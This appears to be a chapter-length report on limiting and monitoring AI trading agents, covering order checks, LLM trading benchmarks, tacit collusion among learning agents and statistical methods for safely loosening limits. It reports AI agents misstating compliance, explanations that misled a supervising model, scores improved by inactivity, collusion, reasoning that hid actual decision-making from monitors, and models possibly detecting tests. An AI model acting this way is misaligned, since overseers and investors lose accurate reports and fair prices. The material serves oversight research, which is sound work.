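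Hand-written rules can be just as arbitrary. In another test, an honest market maker renewed its quotes at regular intervals. It triggered alerts in 39 of 40 sessions when the interval was 170 seconds and in none when it was 190 seconds, though its purpose was the same.

Language models are not yet an obvious replacement for such detectors. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave four models short extracts from simulated trading records and asked whether a marked order belonged to a manipulative pattern. One of them, Kimi K3, caught about 92% of the manipulative orders, but only about 60% of its alerts were correct, even though half the marked orders were manipulative. A simple statistical classifier scored about 90% on both measures, but it was trained on 900 labelled examples that the language models did not see.

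### Tightening the cap

Nandi and colleagues tested how the cap on total quantity affects honest traders, using fixed-rule programs instead of language models. They switched off the cancellation limit so that it would not affect the comparison. Two of the programs buy a given quantity over the session, and the others are market makers. The table shows the change relative to trading with no check.

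| Honest trader | Cap at twice market depth | Cap at once market depth |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled buyer, share of order filled | No change | −19.6 percentage points |
| Buyer using 10-lot slices, share of order filled | No change | −7.8 percentage points |
| Large market maker, volume | +1.7 lots | −60.2 lots |
| Patient market maker, volume | −23.3 lots | −74.5 lots |

With the looser cap, only the patient market maker traded much less, and its profit did not change detectably. With the tighter cap, both the patient and the large market maker lost almost all their business. The large market maker quotes 12 lots at a time and the market depth is about 10, so the tighter cap rejects every quote it makes. Neither cap made a noticeable difference to a small market maker.

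The cost of this limit therefore rises suddenly, even more so than the cost of the volume cap in Borjigin and He's simulation, and it falls on particular customers. An owner who tested the tighter cap only on the small market maker would conclude that it had no cost.

Tightening the cap did reduce the largest gain from price movements that the searches could find. In the standard version of the market, the cap at twice market depth cut this gain by roughly 37% to 44%, and the cap at once market depth cut it by about 59% to 67%. These percentages are only rough, because Nandi and colleagues picked the maximum gains after seeing the test results. When only orders close to the best price affected other traders, which seems more realistic, the looser cap cut the gain by between 0% and 24%, and the tighter cap by about half.

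That improvement does not seem worth shutting out the large market makers, since trading would be more expensive for everyone without them. A cap at 1.5 times market depth may be a better compromise, because it would have admitted a 12-lot quote. Nandi and colleagues did not test any cap between one and two times depth.

The limit on cancellations can do even more harm. In twelve-minute sessions, the stricter check with this limit reduced the large market maker's volume by about 14%. In one-hour sessions the reduction was 75%, because the market maker kept reaching the limit and having to stop. Market makers cancel constantly to keep their prices current, so a rule against frequent cancelling affects them most, and a short test misses most of the effect. The language models' sessions also lasted only twelve minutes.

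### An order that contradicted its explanation

Unlike a network trained on prices, a language model can explain its orders. Luo and colleagues tested whether these explanations were useful. In their simulation, a model starts with $100,000 and makes 30 trading decisions over ten days. The prompt gives it the trading rules, a goal and a temperament, such as "aggressive". Separate software checks each order and rejects any that break a rule or that the account cannot afford. Rejected orders count as attempted breaches and never reach the simulated market.

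In one session the rules copied those of the Chinese stock market, where a share may not trade more than 10% above the previous day's close. The close was $102.30, so the limit was $112.53, but the price had risen to $118.10. The model, an earlier version of DeepSeek, wrote that the share had gone far beyond the 10% band. It then tried to sell 900 shares at $118.10 and wrote, "The order complies with all regulatory constraints."

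The software rejected the order. It also found that the account had bought 100 of the 900 shares that day and could not yet resell them, but the prompt had left this out, so the model could hardly have taken it into account. The prompt did include the price limit. The model applied the arithmetic correctly to that rule, but then concluded the opposite of what the result implied.

Such explanations can mislead whoever checks the order. Luo and colleagues gave four models a set of orders to review, including 128 that the software had rejected. Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, wrongly approved 8 of the 128 when it saw only the rules, the account and the order. When it also saw the trader's explanation, it approved 19. When it was told to check the account figures and each claim in the explanation, it approved 2. The explanations had no clear effect on the other three models. A firm that uses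 one model to supervise another could have the supervising model judge the order before reading the explanation.

### Compliance by inactivity

The software rejected 8.9% of the orders from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% of those from Claude Fable and 18.9% of those from Kimi K3. A fourth model completed too few sessions for a comparable figure. These percentages are averages across sessions, and a session in which the model sends no orders counts as 0% rejected.

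The convention matters because an agent can improve its score by trading in fewer sessions. If two agents each break a rule with 20% of their orders, but one trades in every session and the other in only half, the first scores 20% and the second scores 10%, although the second agent's orders are no better. An agent that never trades gets a perfect score of 0%.

Astra sent no orders in 42.5% of its sessions. The last column of the table gives each model's reported rejection rate divided by the share of its sessions with at least one order.

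| Model | Orders rejected | Decisions that led to a trade | Sessions with no orders | Approximate rejection rate in sessions with orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 15.6% | 42.5% | 15.5% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 38.0% | 10.7% | 12.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 26.2% | 17.2% | 22.8% |

On this measure Claude Fable does better than Astra. The correction is not entirely fair to Astra, because declining to trade may have been the right decision in the sessions where a breach was likely. Luo and colleagues warn that a lower rejection rate does not necessarily mean a better grasp of the rules, so they report activity alongside it.

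The software also rejected a larger share of orders when the prompt told the model to be aggressive rather than conservative. The rates were 14.6% and 3.2% for Astra, and 28.8% and 9.0% for Kimi. The conservative versions also traded less, and the two groups faced different prices, so it's hard to know how much of the lower rejection rate came from better judgement and how much from inactivity.

Whether inactivity is a fault depends on the agent's task. An investor who has asked an agent to protect $100,000 may be pleased if it does nothing for ten days. But an agent with 12,000 shares to buy fails completely if it does nothing, as does a market maker that never quotes. The robot-navigation policy that Tetteh and Fleming tested similarly kept its average cost within budget partly by almost abandoning the task. Any measure of compliance therefore needs a measure of useful work next to it,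 as in the table of Sonnet's and Haiku's trades.

Another approach is to make inactivity itself a breach. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests trading agents in live markets with simulated money and gives them a set of rules in order of priority. The lowest level, called soft preferences, includes one that discourages an agent from staying inactive merely to avoid a breach. The agents make a decision every four hours, and an agent that chooses not to trade at two or more decisions in a row loses points, with the deduction growing as the inactivity continues. It can avoid the deduction if the market is barely moving or if any trade would break a higher-priority rule, but it has to justify its choice.

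The priority order keeps this preference from rewarding a forbidden trade, since an agent can't make up for breaking a hard rule by being active. But two decisions in a row cover only eight hours, and many sensible investors go months without trading. The preference could therefore push an agent into pointless trades that incur fees. Zhao and colleagues partly guard against this with another preference against very small trades. For an agent with a definite task, scoring how much of the task it completed would be simpler.

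The five models in the test, all from 2025 or early 2026, often broke the hard rules too, with pass rates ranging from 61% for Qwen3-Max to 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many breaches came from arithmetic mistakes. A model would use the correct limit on how much of the account it could put into one asset, but make a mistake when adding its new order to its existing holding. An order check does such sums reliably. The problem was not visible in the profits. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both earned about 5.7% over the month, although their pass rates were 68% and 88%.

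### When the enforcement is switched off

Evidence from agents trading real money is scarce, and most of it comes from companies with products to sell. Hygentra, a firm that offers trading agents, has published a study of four of its own, *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026). The study covers 2,627 positions from February to August 2026, of which 18% involved real orders. It reports that 97.5% of the money lost on losing trades fell within the stop levels, the maximum losses set when each position opened.

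Between 13 and 25 August, however, the software did not enforce those stops, because someone had switched off enforcement in a configuration setting during a move to new infrastructure. The agents had begun sending real orders three weeks earlier. Naja and colleagues attribute the lapse to people and infrastructure rather than to a decision by the agents, but an owner relying on the stops lost that protection either way. A hard limit needs its own monitoring, such as a regular test order that the check should reject.

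## Trading agents that collude without breaking a rule

An order check examines one account at a time, so it can't detect harm that several compliant accounts cause together. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market where this happens in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their trading agents learned to compete less fiercely, although nobody had told them to and they could not communicate. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which rivals keep their profits above the competitive level without an agreement. Hall cited an earlier version of the study in his 2024 speech.

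### Two traders who know the value

In each period of the simulation, participants trade a new asset, such as an option about to expire, whose true value becomes public when the period ends. Two speculators know the value in advance and decide how much to buy or sell. Noise traders place random orders. Information-insensitive investors buy when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell when it is above. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, without knowing who placed which.

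When one speculator buys, the price rises for both. Suppose the asset is worth $1.20 more than usual, and the price rises by 10 cents for every 100 shares the two speculators buy in total. If each buys 400 shares, the price rises by 80 cents, which leaves a profit of 40 cents a share. The table shows what one speculator earns.

| | Rival buys 300 | Rival buys 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Speculator buys 300 | $180 | $150 |
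| Speculator buys 400 | $200 | $160 |

Buying 400 is more profitable whatever the rival does, so two speculators who care only about the current period will each buy 400 and earn $160. A cartel would have each of them buy 300 and earn $180. Dou and colleagues measure collusion by where the actual profit falls between these two results:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit).

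A Δ of 0 means full competition and a Δ of 1 means a perfect cartel. In the example, a profit of $175 gives a high Δ of 0.75, even though it is only about 9% more than the competitive profit.

The speculators in the simulation are Q-learning agents, like the one Byrd trained. Each agent observes the current asset's value and the previous asset's value and price, then chooses one of 15 order sizes. Its reward is its own profit. With ten possible values for each asset and 31 possible prices, an agent can face 3,100 situations. It keeps an estimate for each order size in each situation, or 46,500 estimates in total. It begins by choosing at random and gradually shifts to the order size with the highest estimate. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each type of market, continuing each one until neither agent's strategy had changed for a million periods.

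### Punishment through the price

With very little noise, Δ averaged about 0.75 and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. The agents followed a price-trigger strategy, in which they traded cautiously while prices moved moderately but both traded aggressively for a short time after an unusually large move. An agent never sees its rival's order, but when there is little noise, an unusually large price move almost always means somebody traded more than usual.

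The aggressive trading works as a punishment. In the example, a speculator who breaks ranks and buys 400 shares gains $20 immediately. If both speculators then buy 400 for the next two periods, the one who broke ranks earns $160 instead of $180 in each. In the main simulations, each period's profit is worth 95% as much as the previous period's. At that rate, the two losses are worth about $37 today, more than the $20 gain. At 50%, they would be worth only $15, and breaking ranks would be profitable. In the quiet market, agents that gave future profits more weight did collude more.

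Two experiments support this explanation. Dou and colleagues forced one agent to trade more aggressively for a single period. That agent gained and its rival lost. In the next period, both traded aggressively and both lost. They also trained agents that could not see the previous price. Δ fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the original agents had been using the price to deter each other from trading aggressively.

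The agents needed no concept of punishment to learn this. While both choose at random, large orders do well on average, so both agents start by favouring them. Both then keep placing large orders at the same time, and their estimates for those orders fall. Their estimates for small orders barely change, because they seldom place any. Eventually, after a moderate price move, the estimate for a large order drops below the estimate for a small one. Both agents then switch to small orders in that situation, and the higher profits reinforce the switch. After a large price move, a large order is still the best choice because the other agent places one too.

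### Collusion by excessive caution

When noise is high, a trader can infer little about the rival's order from a large price move. Dou and colleagues prove that even fully rational traders could not sustain collusion through price triggers in such a market. Their agents still earned more than the competitive profit because of a flaw in how they learned.

Suppose a trading agent's rival buys 400 shares, so that a large order is really worth $160 to the agent and a small one $150. A few unlucky trades push the agent's estimate for the large order down to $140. The agent switches to small orders and never finds out that $140 was too low, because it no longer places large ones. If lucky trades had instead pushed the estimate up to $180, the agent would have kept placing large orders and the estimate would have drifted back towards $160. Luck also affects large orders more, because a random $1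 move in the price changes the result of a 400-share order by $400 but that of a 300-share order by only $300. The agents therefore tend to discard aggressive strategies too early, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning.

The agents in the noisy market were not punishing each other. When Dou and colleagues forced one agent to trade more, it earned more and its rival did not react, yet the agent immediately went back to trading less. Trading too little was a mistake that cost each agent money, but each gained more from its rival's mistake than it lost from its own.

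More noise weakens price-trigger collusion and strengthens over-pruning, so Δ is high when noise is low or high, and lower in between. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) summarises this as collusion at low and high noise but not in the middle, whereas the original paper reports some collusion at every noise level.

Price triggers need a market with very little random trading. The model's formulas imply that a speculator's average order is a little over 100 units. Price triggers were the main mechanism only when the typical noise order was below about 3 units, and by about 20 units over-pruning was the main one. Random trading in most real markets is probably larger than 3% of one fund's order, so over-pruning may be the more realistic danger. When there were few information-insensitive investors, over-pruning was the only mechanism at every noise level.

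### What other investors lose

In the quiet market, each agent earned about 54 units per period, and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108 in total. Dou and colleagues use these investors to represent people who trade on price patterns, and institutions such as pension funds that buy options as a hedge. Informed traders take money from uninformed ones under competition too. Collusion raised profits by about 10%, so these investors would have lost roughly 98 without it.

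In the noisy market the agents again earned about 54 each. Of their combined profit, 88 came from information-insensitive investors and 20 from noise traders. When noise was two and a half times higher still, the noise traders lost about 125 and the information-insensitive investors gained 16.

Collusion also made the market work less well in three ways, under both mechanisms. It reduced liquidity, measured by how little a random order changes the market maker's holdings. It made prices less informative, with informativeness defined as the variance of the speculators' orders divided by the variance of the noise orders. It also left prices further from true values. In the example, a Δ of 0.75 means that each speculator buys 350 shares instead of 400, so the gap between price and value grows from 40 to 50 cents. If the speculators' orders are always an eighth smaller, informativeness falls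 by about 23%, because variance scales with the square of order size.

### Why limits on each agent miss the problem

A colluding agent in this market looks like a prudent trader. It places smaller orders than a competitive agent, never cancels them and never trades with itself. It would pass the order checks and surveillance rules described so far, and an auditor who read its complete records would find only modest, profitable trades. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, makes the general point that no single firm's records can show whether agents are colluding.

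A limit can even cause the same harm as collusion. Suppose a regulator caps both speculators in the example at 300 shares. Each buys 300 and earns $180, the full cartel profit, without having learned anything. The usual way of measuring the cost of a limit is misleading here. Capping one agent costs its owner $10 if the rival still buys 400, but capping both raises each owner's profit by $20 at the expense of other investors. Penalties for volatile profits could have a similar effect, since they make every agent more cautious.

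Testing an agent alone will not reveal the problem either because, as Goldstein argues, each agent learns from an environment made up partly of the others. A tester with access to both agents could repeat the forced-deviation experiment and watch for retaliation. That would expose price triggers but not over-pruning, where the rival does not respond to the deviation. To find over-pruning, the tester would have to check whether the agent could earn more by trading more. A firm has good reason to run that test, since over-pruning costs it money, but a firm that profits from everyone's caution has less reason to share the result with its competitors.

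### Weaker learners are not always safer

One possible response is to restrict what the agents can remember or how cleverly they can learn. Hiding the previous price eliminated collusion in the quiet market. It did not hurt honest traders in the simulation, because each asset's value was unrelated to the last one's and the old price therefore had no legitimate use. However, a real trading agent that could not see recent prices would be almost useless. In a noisy market, the agents were already learning to ignore the previous price, so hiding it would probably change little.

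Dou and colleagues warn that limits on memory or complexity can make over-pruning worse. An agent's memory depends on its forgetting rate, α, which is the fraction of the way it moves its estimate towards the latest result after each trade. With α at 0.01, as in the main simulations, the last 100 results for an action determine about 63% of its estimate. With α at 0.1, the last ten results determine about 65%, so a short run of bad luck is enough to make the agent abandon a good strategy. Dou and colleagues report in a March 2025 draft that faster forgetting raised the agents' collusive profits in noisy markets. When α was close enough to zero, the agents learned to trade aggressively even with high noise.

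The draft also describes agents that could choose their own forgetting rate. They sometimes all settled on less advanced learning, although any one of them could have earned more by improving if the others didn't change. If one firm improved its learner, the others would be pushed to improve theirs, and all of them would earn less. A regulator who required simple algorithms could therefore protect the agents' profits from competition.

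More capable agents can do a different kind of damage. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, by the same researchers, studies agents that anticipate how their trades will affect later prices. According to Goldstein's summary, these agents learned to respond to good news by pushing the price above the asset's true value and then selling as it fell back, profiting from investors who follow trends. They coordinated this without communicating. Making a learner weaker or stronger therefore does not reliably make the group safer.

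### Does the result depend on the simulation?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour. Agents collude if their profits exceed the competitive level and each could gain in the short term, at the others' expense, by trading differently. They concede that over-pruning might not count as collusion under a stricter definition used in earlier research. Brown's objection has some merit as a point about blame, particularly for over-pruning, which is closer to a shared mistake than a conspiracy, but the label doesn't change how much investors lose by getting worse prices.

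Training time is a more serious difficulty. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period per second during a normal American trading day, 20 million periods is more than three years, and 50 billion is more than 8,000. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such agents in simulated markets, where periods pass much faster. Their own experiments took up to six hours each on 400 processor cores. This answers the objection about speed, but the agent would be training against stand-ins for its real competitors, as in Hall's sandbox. Nobody has shown that two agents trained separately in simulation would still collude when they met in a real market.

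Newer methods can learn faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulated two firms that set product prices using soft actor-critic, a more advanced method based on neural networks. The firms could reach a collusive result within 50,000 periods, which is just over two trading days at one period per second. In 36% of the simulations, the agents had learned punishments that made undercutting for one period unprofitable. But Frick's market has no noise, so it is closest to the quiet market in which price triggers worked.

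Frick's result also weakens the objection that collusion occurs only with simple Q-learning. Dou and colleagues argue that giving their agents so little information made collusion harder, and that a longer price history increased collusion through price triggers. Evidence from trading with neural networks is thinner. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites work by Cont and Xiong in which market makers using deep reinforcement learning settled on a wider gap between buying and selling prices than competition would produce.

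The agents in the main simulations also shared the same learning method and settings. The March draft says that this similarity helps both kinds of collusion but isn't strictly necessary, and that real firms may become similar by building on the same underlying models. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) adds to Hall's worry about similar models by arguing that a market of naive traders can produce sensible prices if their mistakes are independent, but that similar agents may all make the same mistakes. Over-pruning seems especially vulnerable to a different kind of trader, because a newcomer that noticed the others' caution could trade more and keep the profit, and nobody in the noisy market would retaliate.

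Goldstein is confident that the results carry over to real markets because the algorithms, unlike people, cannot detect whether they are in a laboratory. That is true of algorithms that use a table of estimates, though the simulated market can still differ from the real one. It is less true of language models, which may detect that they are being tested.

### Language models that collude

Language models start with knowledge of how businesses compete, so they do not need millions of periods to learn to collude. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes one experiment in which pricing agents based on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions moved those prices up or down. In another experiment, firms run by language models divided markets between them. A third used software to search for effective prompts and found some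 that produced stable tacit collusion near the monopoly price. The strategy also worked in new markets.

These experiments mostly concern the sale of products. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) comes closer to finance, because a continuous double auction matches buyers and sellers as orders arrive, much as an exchange does. It studies sellers built on language models, and the survey reports that they colluded much more when they could message each other. Pressure from an authority figure also increased collusion, and regulatory oversight reduced it.

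A supervisor who checks only the models' reasoning for signs of collusion could clear an agent that is still overcharging. In a study that the survey describes, the most collusive model stated its intention to cooperate, but its stated reasoning did not faithfully reflect how it made decisions. The model with the most faithful reasoning also kept prices above the competitive level.

A market that mixes both kinds of agent may behave differently from either experiment. In *Ex Machina*, Q-learning investors and language-model investors played a simple coordination game, and they differed in how readily they coordinated and how they reacted to economic changes. A supervisor would therefore need to know which kinds of agent are trading, as well as how many.

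### Remedies for the group

Adding competitors is the most promising remedy in the original study. As the number of speculators rose from two to nine, collusion generally weakened in both the quiet and the noisy market, although in the quiet market it began to weaken only at around four speculators. Liquidity and informativeness also improved. This remedy doesn't require anyone to inspect the agents or know which mechanism causes the collusion. But the nine agents still learned in the same way, and a regulator can't easily create more firms that can predict what an asset is worth.

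A firm can reduce over-pruning by lowering the forgetting rate and training for longer. The extra training would cost money, but the agent would be more profitable, at least until competitors did the same. Better learning does not protect against collusion in a market quiet enough for price triggers.

The rules of the marketplace can also change what agents learn. Dou and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest of online platforms whose sellers use pricing algorithms. It found that platform design could benefit consumers, but might need to treat sellers differently according to their past behaviour. An online shop can do this by showing cheaper sellers more prominently. Favouring traders with a competitive history would be a much larger change for an exchange, which usually gives priority to the best price and then to the earliest order. Dou and colleagues did not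 test this.

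## Widening the limits as safety evidence accumulates

Tight limits have a cost, which other investors bore in the example of the two capped speculators. An owner therefore has reason to loosen a limit once the evidence suggests that the agent will behave safely with more freedom. But the most direct evidence comes from trying the looser limit, which may be unsafe. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) proposes an algorithm for this problem, SafeOpt, which tries a new setting only if results from similar settings already imply that the new one is safe. The next section covers the law's version of controlled release.

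### How SafeOpt enlarges the safe set

SafeOpt searches for the setting x that maximizes an unknown function f(x), while avoiding settings where f(x) is below a threshold h. In one of Sui and colleagues' examples, x is a film and f(x) is a viewer's rating of it. In another, x is a pattern of electrical stimulation for rats with spinal injuries, and f(x) is the muscle response. Each test measures f(x) with random error.

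The owner has to supply at least one setting that is safe. SafeOpt then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each setting an estimate and a range of uncertainty. The range is narrow near tested settings and wide far from them. Its lower end, ℓ(x), is a value that f(x) is unlikely to fall below. SafeOpt also needs a number L, the most that f can change per unit of distance between two settings. It adds a setting x′ to the safe set if the set already contains a setting x with

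ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between them. The new setting then clears the threshold even if f(x) is as low as its bound and f falls as steeply as L allows on the way to x′.

SafeOpt chooses its next test from the safe settings that could still be the best and those where a good result would let it enlarge the safe set. It tests the one with the most uncertain outcome, updates the model and repeats. One viewer in the film data had given *Return of the Jedi* the top rating. SafeOpt started from that film, and its first four recommendations all scored above the threshold. On its fourth try, an algorithm with no safety rule recommended a film the viewer disliked.

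Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every test in the run is safe. With the same probability, SafeOpt eventually finds a setting within ε of the best one it can safely reach. Halving ε takes at least four times as many tests. The proof assumes that the starting settings are safe, that L is large enough and that the random errors are bounded. It also assumes a bound B on how irregular f can be, and this assumption has turned out to be the most troublesome.

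### A position cap as the setting

The following example run uses invented numbers. A trading agent has a cap on how many shares it may hold, and its owner can bear an average loss of $10,000 on the worst tenth of days. The safety margin is $10,000 minus the agent's actual average loss on those days. The owner wants the margin to stay above $1,000 and believes that it falls by at most $10 for each share added to the cap. Each test is long enough to estimate the margin to within $500.

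| Cap tested | Estimated margin | Lower bound | Largest cap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $3,500 | $3,000 | 700 |
| 700 | $2,700 | $2,200 | 820 |
| 820 | $2,000 | $1,500 | 870 |
| 870 | $1,700 | $1,200 | 890 |
| 890 | $1,580 | $1,080 | 898 |

At a cap of 500, the lower bound is $2,000 above the threshold. At $10 a share, that leaves room for another 200 shares, so the owner may test a cap of 700. The steps then shrink, and the cap never gets far past 900. If the estimates are right and the margin keeps falling by $6 a share, a cap of about 987 would be safe, so uncertainty keeps the cap more than 80 shares lower than it could be. Testing for four times as long would halve the error to $250, and the owner could then raise the cap to as much as 923 after the test at 890.

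This is simpler than SafeOpt, whose Gaussian process would also use the results at 820 and 870 to narrow the range at 890. SafeOpt could therefore probably widen the limit a little further with the same data.

### Thirty tests on a quadrotor

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) describes the first use of SafeOpt on a real robot. The robot was a small drone with four rotors, and two adjustable numbers set how strongly its controller corrected the drone's position and speed. In each test, the drone had to move one metre, and the researchers scored five seconds of flight. The algorithm could choose from 10,000 combinations of the two numbers, some of which were certain to cause a crash.

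SafeOpt began with a stable but poor controller. Its first few tests stayed very close to that starting point. It then took larger steps to enlarge the safe set, and finally made small adjustments around the best controller. After 30 tests, it had found a controller that moved the drone quickly and smoothly, and no test had fallen below the safety threshold. An ordinary optimiser would have started with the controller settings whose performance was most uncertain, and those settings make the drone unstable.

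Berkenkamp and colleagues left out L, because it was one more number to choose, and admitted any combination whose own lower bound cleared the threshold. Sui and colleagues had allowed for this change, but their proof also requires an uncertainty range that depends on the number of tests. The drone experiment instead used a fixed range of two standard deviations.

### Why the guarantee often fails in practice

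That shortcut can be dangerous. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function with a fixed range of two standard deviations, and 2,862 runs included an unsafe test. With the range that the theory requires and the correct value of B, no runs did. When they set B too low, at 2.5, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although the theoretical limit was 1% of runs. The drone's clean record is consistent with these results because it comes from a single sequence of tests.

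An owner can't easily avoid the mistake, because nobody knows how to derive B from practical knowledge of a system. A very high B may make the range of uncertainty so wide that SafeOpt never leaves its starting settings. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that as long as safety depends on B, nobody can currently ensure that these algorithms are safe in practice.

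Fiedler and colleagues propose a repair called LoSBO, which makes safety independent of the Gaussian process. If a test at x returns the measurement y, and the random error is never larger than E, then LoSBO admits x′ when

y − E − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h.

If L and E are right, the guarantee is then certain rather than probable. The Gaussian process still helps choose the next test, but a bad model can only slow the search. An engineer may well know a sensor's largest error, but a trading firm is unlikely to have a reliable E, because one day's loss can be many times larger than any in its records.

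L is also hard to know in a market. In the illustration, the agent's orders might begin to move prices once it holds more than 600 shares. The margin might then fall by $5 for each added share up to 600 and by $30 for each one after that. It would reach zero at 700 shares, although the rule admitted 700 after a good result at 500. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the owner cannot estimate L by experiment first, because those experiments would have to be safe too.

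Other researchers try to estimate B during the run. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far, and chooses a B that is high compared with the irregularity of those functions. The method worked on simulated robots and a real pendulum. Its guarantee assumes that the true function's irregularity comes from the same distribution as that of the random functions, which an owner can't check either. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) give newer ways to calculate the range of uncertainty, but both still need a safe starting set.

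A weaker guarantee may be more useful for trading. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a version of SafeOpt that lets the owner choose the maximum share of unsafe tests. The paper's own method limits how often a new choice does worse than an existing safe policy by more than a set amount. This comparison suits trading because an $8,000 loss on a terrible day is not evidence against a looser cap if the agent would have lost $7,900 under the old one.

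### Accepting a new policy only on a lower bound

Retraining changes an agent's whole policy, and there may be no meaningful way to measure the distance between the old and new versions. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) compares their performance instead, accepting a new policy only if a lower bound on its performance is at least as high as a baseline, such as the old policy's average.

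Suppose the old policy saves $100 a day, and the new one appears to save $120 a day on average, though its daily savings have a standard deviation of $100. With 25 days of data, the 95% lower bound on the new policy's average is about $86, so the owner keeps the old policy. With 100 days of data and the same $120 estimate, the bound is about $103, and the owner can switch.

The data can come from the old policy, so the owner doesn't have to run the new one to test it. Thomas and colleagues weight each recorded session by

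w = product over all decisions of (new policy's probability of the action) / (old policy's probability of the action).

A session full of actions that the new policy favours therefore counts for more. This weighting works best when sessions are short. If the new policy is 1% more likely to take each of 480 recorded actions, that day gets a weight of about 119, compared with less than 0.01 if it is 1% less likely to take each of them. An estimate for a minute-by-minute trading agent could therefore depend almost entirely on a few days.

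Searching through many candidates also raises the chance that one of them looks good by luck. Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the data to choose a single candidate and the rest to test it. On a standard task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, their strictest test needed about 900 recorded sessions to approve an improvement, or 400 with a more careful search. A test that estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data needed as few as 50, but its guarantee is only approximate. The methods wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time on this task, well below the 5% allowed.

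All these guarantees assume that the future resembles the data. Thomas and colleagues note that firms often retrain their ad-selection policies daily because this assumption fails. Markets probably change at least as quickly as the habits of people who click on ads.

### What a clean record proves

For many limits, the natural evidence is a count of breaches. If an agent breaches a limit in a fraction p of sessions, and the sessions are independent, the chance of n clean sessions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives a 5% chance of such a record is

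p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

An owner can therefore be 95% confident that the breach rate is no higher than about 3/n.

| Clean sessions | Highest plausible breach rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Nandi and colleagues ran 120 sessions for some combinations of model, prompt and order check. Even if all 120 were clean and independent, the true breach rate could still be as high as 2.5%. Showing that breaches happen at most once in 10,000 days would take about 30,000 clean days, or 120 years of trading.

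Whether a bound of 2.5% is good enough depends on how much harm a breach would do. Over 250 trading days, it allows an average of about six breaches. If each costs $1,000, the owner may accept the risk. If each could cost $5 million, the expected loss could be as high as $31 million a year, and no realistic number of clean sessions would justify removing the limit. It should stay in place unless there is a proof or other strong evidence about how the agent works.

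The count is still useful after a single breach, but the bound rises to about 4.7/n. With one breach in 120 sessions, the highest plausible rate is almost 4%, and it falls back to 2.5% at about 190 total sessions if there is no second breach.

Sessions are often less independent than they look. If an owner runs ten sessions on each of 12 market days, and all ten sessions on a day tend to go well or badly together, the evidence is closer to 12 sessions than to 120, and the bound is about 22%. The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If shocks happen on 1% of days, 300 days without a breach include only about three shocks, and three shocks without a breach are consistent with a breach rate as high as 63% during shocks. This matters for an agent like Hall's Flo, whose harmful incentive appears only when the market is already falling.

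The count should include attempted breaches, because a working order check keeps the record of completed trades clean however the agent behaves.

### Looking at the data more than once

The 3/n rule assumes that the owner chooses n in advance and checks the result once. But an owner is likely to start a new count after a breach. An agent with a breach rate of 2.5% has a 4.8% chance of completing 120 clean sessions in one attempt. If the owner allows ten attempts, the agent has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten attempts would take fewer than 400 sessions on average, because a breach ends most attempts early.

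Thomas and colleagues originally wrote that if each round of their method has a probability δ of approving a bad policy, the probability of approving one over k rounds is at most 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this upper bound to kδ. With δ at 5%, the upper bound after ten rounds is 50% instead of 10%.

The simplest fix is to divide the permitted chance of error among the attempts. An owner who plans at most ten attempts could allow a 0.5% chance of error in each, which keeps the total below 5%. But each attempt would then require 210 clean sessions instead of 120.

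A sequential test is often cheaper and lets the owner look after every session. Suppose a breach rate of 0.5% is acceptable and one of 2.5% is not. The owner starts a score at 1 and updates it after each session:

- after a clean session, multiply the score by 0.995/0.975, or about 1.02;
- after a breach, multiply it by 0.005/0.025, or 0.2.

Each ratio compares how likely the result is at the acceptable rate with how likely it is at the unacceptable rate. The owner loosens the limit if the score reaches 20.

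If the true breach rate is 2.5%, these multipliers average 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching $20. At higher breach rates, the odds are worse for the gambler. The chance of wrongly loosening the limit is therefore at most 5%, however often the owner checks the score. An agent with no breaches needs 148 sessions to earn a looser limit, only 28 more than with the 3/n rule, and each breach adds about 79 sessions.

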